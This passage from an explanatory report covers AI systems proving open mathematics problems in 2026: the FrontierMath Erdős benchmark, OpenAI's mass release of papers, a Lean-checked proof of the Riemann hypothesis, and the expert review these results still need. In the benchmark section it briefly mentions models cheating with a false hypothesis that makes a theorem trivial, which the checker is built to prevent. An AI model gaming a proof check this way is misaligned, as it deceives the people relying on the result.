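| Apparently new | 5 |

Experts therefore graded 40 solutions for each new one. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), written that November, counts only four problems that Aletheia solved autonomously, so even the count in the last row differs between sources.

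Famous problems listed as open are less likely to have been solved already, because many people would notice a solution.

### FrontierMath Erdős

Bloom had criticised the use of his website as a benchmark because its problems vary so much in difficulty and importance. Many of the problems AI had solved were obscure, and their solutions were simple modifications of well-known techniques. For FrontierMath Erdős, which Epoch published in September 2026, he chose 68 of the 652 problems still open. He required that a human solution to each would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. According to Burnham, Bloom estimated that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre.

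Epoch stated each conjecture in Lean, and a model had to prove either the conjecture or its negation. A program called Comparator checked that the model had proved exactly the original statement without adding axioms. This prevents models from cheating with a false hypothesis that makes a theorem trivial. The models had no internet access, but they could search 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. Each model had one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours.

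A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems, or 3%. Two older OpenAI models (GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) and two from Anthropic (Claude Fable 5 and 5.1) solved none.

GPT-6 Astra was better than the four other models at the two problems it solved. When Epoch ran it on them again, it solved one in all six attempts and the other in all four, always for less than $300. A model equally good at these problems would very probably have solved both, but the four others solved neither. The two-problem lead alone could have been luck, because if all the problems were equally hard, a model as good as GPT-6 Astra would score zero about 13% of the time.

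Epoch also tried the other problems again, with larger budgets and different set-ups. GPT-6 Astra solved three more:

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cheapest solution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 74, colouring nearly two-colourable networks | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 |
| 126, prime factors of sums | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 |
| 1, sets with distinct sums | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 |
| 548, trees inside networks | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
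| 571, growth rates in networks | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

All these attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run. That run cost about $10,000 per solution, while each of the three additional solutions cost more than $60,000.

Problem 1 dates from 1931 and concerns sets of n whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same sum. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} has this property, and so does {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest member is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest number must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The best earlier construction got the fraction down to about 22%. GPT-6 Astra proved that the fraction can be as small as you like, so the conjecture is false.

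The proof of problem 548 is short enough to outline. The problem is a 1962 conjecture by Erdős and Sós that a network with n points and more than (k − 2)n/2 connections contains every tree with k points, as long as k is at most n. A tree is a connected network without loops. For k = 4, the conjecture requires more than n connections. Having n connections is not always enough, because a network of separate triangles has n connections and contains no tree with four points.

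GPT-6 Astra counted a set of marked lists in two ways. Each list contains the network's n points in some order, with a mark on one point that is connected to the first. Each point comes first in (n − 1)! orders, and the network's m connections have 2m ends, so there are 2m(n − 1)! marked lists. An argument by induction shows that if the network lacks some tree with k points, there are at most (k − 2)n! such lists. Dividing by 2(n − 1)! gives m ≤ (k − 2)n/2, which is the conjecture. Bloom, who wrote the summary of the proof, found it surprisingly short and elegant.

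The 3% score probably understates what GPT-6 Astra could do in ordinary prose, because a model also has to write its proof in Lean. An earlier AI solution of Erdős's unit distance problem took 18 pages in prose, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, most of which proved a deep theorem that the prose version could cite.

By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to the benchmark page that accompanies Adamczewski and Bloom's paper. Many of the new solutions came from a single release by OpenAI. The count includes solutions produced outside Epoch's limits, so it is not an updated benchmark score.

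### OpenAI's 372 problems

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 open problems, written by an unreleased internal model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer report in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. OpenAI considered 63% of the 372 fully solved and another 27% solved in special cases. About 42% came with complete Lean proofs.

One of the results was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns a kind of colouring puzzle. Each connection in a network has a rule that matches every colour at one end with exactly one colour at the other. If all the rules can be satisfied at once, a solution is easy to find by choosing a colour for one point, letting the rules determine the rest, and trying another colour if that fails. The conjecture is that, with enough colours, it is NP-hard to tell a puzzle in which almost all the rules can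 be satisfied, say 99%, from one in which not even 1% can be. Computer scientists believe no fast general method exists for NP-hard problems.

The proof has a Lean version. In "The Mathocalypse" (October 2026), Scott Aaronson reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, described the proof's construction as completely new. Her description is a specialist's judgement of whether the construction derives from earlier work, which Lean cannot assess.

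OpenAI partly answered Tao's criticisms by disclosing how many problems it had tried. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* also reports that each result took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing time. But OpenAI published the prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results.

By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14 others, though Leech and colleagues note that repairs are normal in frontier mathematics. In the Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard attributes three retractions to a sign error in papers without Lean code. These early numbers are a minimum, since few people can have read many of the papers in four days.

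An error can also affect more than one paper. Hilbert's tenth problem for the rational numbers is the question of whether a program could decide, for any polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a solution in fractions. OpenAI's 62-page paper on this problem relies on two other new results from the same release, so a referee would need to trust or check all three papers.

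### Why 3% and 9% are not comparable

OpenAI got 372 results from about 4,000 problems, a success rate of about 9%. GPT-6 Astra had scored 3% on FrontierMath Erdős a month earlier, but the difference does not mean that OpenAI's newer model was three times as good.

The first difference is what counts as a success. Epoch accepts only a complete Lean proof of the whole conjecture or its negation. OpenAI's figure would fall to about 6% if it included only fully solved problems, and to about 4% if it included only results with complete Lean proofs.

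The problems also differ. Bloom chose his 68 for their difficulty and interest, while OpenAI chose its own 4,000. A developer can raise its success rate just by choosing more promising problems. Leech and colleagues contrast the 9% with a 45% rate from an earlier OpenAI announcement, but the lower rate surely doesn't mean the model had become worse.

Epoch set a limit of $300 for every attempt, including failures. OpenAI's average of three hours is only for results, so it excludes the time the model spent on the roughly 3,600 problems it failed to solve. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that each result cost between $100 and $1,000.

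Comparing the models on the same problems would be more informative. In Epoch's attempts, GPT-6 Astra never solved 12 of the 17 FrontierMath Erdős problems that now have solutions. If OpenAI's internal model solved even half of those 12, its success rate on Bloom's list was about 9%, the same as on OpenAI's list. That would suggest that Bloom's problems were no harder for the internal model than OpenAI's, and that GPT-6 Astra scored lower because it was a weaker model, had a smaller budget or had to write its proofs in Lean.

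### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all zeros of the zeta function, apart from a simple and fully understood family, lie on the vertical line where the real part is 1/2. The zeta function encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. The closer the other zeros are to this line, the more accurately a standard formula predicts how many primes there are below a given number.

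AI models made quick progress on the Riemann hypothesis in 2026. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that an unreleased version of Claude tried and failed to prove the hypothesis in August, but raised the proven minimum share of zeros on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%. In October, OpenAI's release included a 199-page proof that no zero has a real part above 7/8. Ignoring smaller factors, this limits the error in the predicted number of primes below x to x^(7/8). For x = 10²⁴, that limit is 10²¹, or about 5% of the primes below x. The full hypothesis would reduce the limit to about 10¹².

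On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified it as correct the next day.

Their certificate covers four points that Buzzard had set out eight days earlier. First, the formal statement has to be the right one. It was already in mathlib, and experts in number theory had vetted it. Second, the code has to compile, and dozens of people confirmed that it did. Third, the code has to prove that statement and not a similar one. The communities copied the statement into a separate file and used two independent tools to compare it with Alpöge's theorem.

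Fourth, the proof must not exploit a bug in Lean. Lean's developers had published a report on a bug of this kind in August, so several checkers, written in different programming languages, examined the exported proof. Two of these checkers come with formal proofs, based on set theory, that they cannot accept a false theorem.

This is stronger evidence of correctness than a human referee could provide for a proof of this size, but much weaker evidence of what Claude can do alone. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a Quanta report that contrasts Alpöge's months of expert guidance with OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", which suggests that he contributed more at the start. A single success also cannot show how often such an effort would work.

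Written versions of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge did not release one that people could read. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof has to be something people can share and understand, and that AI proofs like this one are not.

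Their definition fits much of what mathematicians want from a proof, but it does not make the result less certain. Many theorems begin "assuming the Riemann hypothesis", and mathematicians can now use those theorems without the assumption. But they don't yet have a method they could apply to another problem. The 17 million lines may contain one, but somebody has to find it. By contrast, anyone who knows some combinatorics can follow the double count in problem 548 and try it on other problems.

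### What a checked proof leaves to experts

It was easy to check that the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis was the intended one, because experts had written and vetted it before anyone had a proof. By mid-November, nobody had systematically made the same checks for most of OpenAI's October results. On the social network Mathstodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes Buzzard's count that the Lean code for about 38 of 290 OpenAI theorems does not state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary, though one that Buzzard considers impressive. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered the main theorems, but a reader who saw only "with Lean code" could easily assume that it did.

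Sometimes the original question is ambiguous. In a separate Google DeepMind project, an AI agent searched for formal proofs of 353 statements from Erdős problems and settled nine. The nine come from seven problems, only four of which Adamczewski and Bloom count as unambiguously solved. One of the others, problem 741, depends on what Erdős meant by "density", roughly the share of whole numbers that belong to a set.

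The meaning of density matters because some sets have an upper and a lower density but no exact density. For example, numbers with an odd number of digits make up about 91% of the numbers up to 999 but only about 9% of those up to 9,999, and the share keeps swinging between these values. Their upper density is therefore about 91% and their lower density about 9%. In problem 741, the agent disproved the claim for exact density and proved it for upper density. The version for lower density is still open. Lean can confirm both results, but only someone who knows the subject can say which version Erdős would have wanted.

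**Importance.** Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI's release includes apparent proofs for 90 of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics, but AI models ranked the problems. Bloom acknowledges that his list is subjective too, but other mathematicians can argue with his reasons. He singles out three Erdős problems that AI had solved by August, including the unit distance problem, as famous questions that many papers had already addressed.

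Experts also have to judge how new an idea is, and an important result can come from adapting existing methods. OpenAI's 199-page paper on the zeta function describes its main contribution as making two existing methods work together, but the number theorist Frank Calegari called the result one that "no one ever imagined would be proved without also getting RH" (the Riemann hypothesis).

A commentator quoted by theHigherGeometer thought most of OpenAI's papers were hard to read, even for experts. One reader asked Claude for a clearer version of the Unique Games proof and got one, so at least some of the difficulty was avoidable.

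Tao warns that models can also make a proof too smooth. When human authors find a step hard, they often leave signs of it, such as an apology, an unusually careful lemma or a change of notation. These signs show the reader where to slow down. In a polished AI proof, the hardest step may look as easy as the rest.

Formal proofs do not have to cite the papers their ideas came from, so someone has to search for earlier work before crediting an AI system with a solution. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes such a search for what it calls the first recognised case of an AI system solving an Erdős problem autonomously. A volunteer searched the literature and found no earlier solution, after often finding them for other problems that AI had supposedly solved. People also had to settle whether a human's observation had helped the system, and Tao vouched that it had not.

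Disputes about credit are harder to settle when a company keeps its records private. In September OpenAI announced that its internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations for how fluids move. Mathematicians had already been exchanging rumours about the origins of the proof, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. OpenAI denied all the allegations, and a formal check of the proof could not show who was right about its origins.

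### More proofs than readers

In August, Tao predicted that AI systems would produce proofs faster than people could check them, write them up clearly or work them into the rest of mathematics. Bloom's website already showed signs of this. It had dozens of AI-generated proofs, many of which no expert had offered to check, and some of the people who submitted them said they were not qualified to check them.

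OpenAI then released 722 papers in one day. First Proof needed 30 reviewers for 45 solutions that October, and at that rate the whole release would need about 480 reviewers. Many of OpenAI's papers are much longer than First Proof's solutions. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) describes the 199-page proof as unusual among recent AI proofs because human experts have worked through it. Experts were likely to read it because it is one of the most important results in the release.

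*How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) reports that mathematicians' reactions ranged from excitement to frustration. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) recounts a lunch at which one mathematician said, "I think I have chosen a good time to retire." In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen describes seeing a problem on OpenAI's list that he had spent a couple of years on in graduate school. That struggle led to some of his proudest work and taught him that he could solve hard problems. A student who can get the answer from a model may not have the same experience.

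Enthusiasts responded by calling for all mathematics to be formalised as soon as possible. Avigad and colleagues like the goal but fear that rushing it would do lasting damage. Formalisation also does little about the shortage of readers, because it replaces only the part of refereeing that checks whether each step is valid.

AI systems can help with that part of written proofs too. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, another mathematician posted a 940-page human-written draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo. Torres reports that readers using AI models found problems in it within hours, while human referees would have needed months. Finding an error is enough to reject a proof, but readers still have to work out what a correct proof means.

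OpenAI has promised to fund workshops and conferences on the major results that AI produces. Tao wants mathematicians to give less credit for proving something first and more for explaining, refereeing and organising what others have proved. He suggests people should not publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it, and that a proof nobody can explain is incomplete even if a program has checked it. Alpöge's proof does not yet meet that standard. Aaronson expects the proof to be found correct but thinks extracting its ideas will take years.
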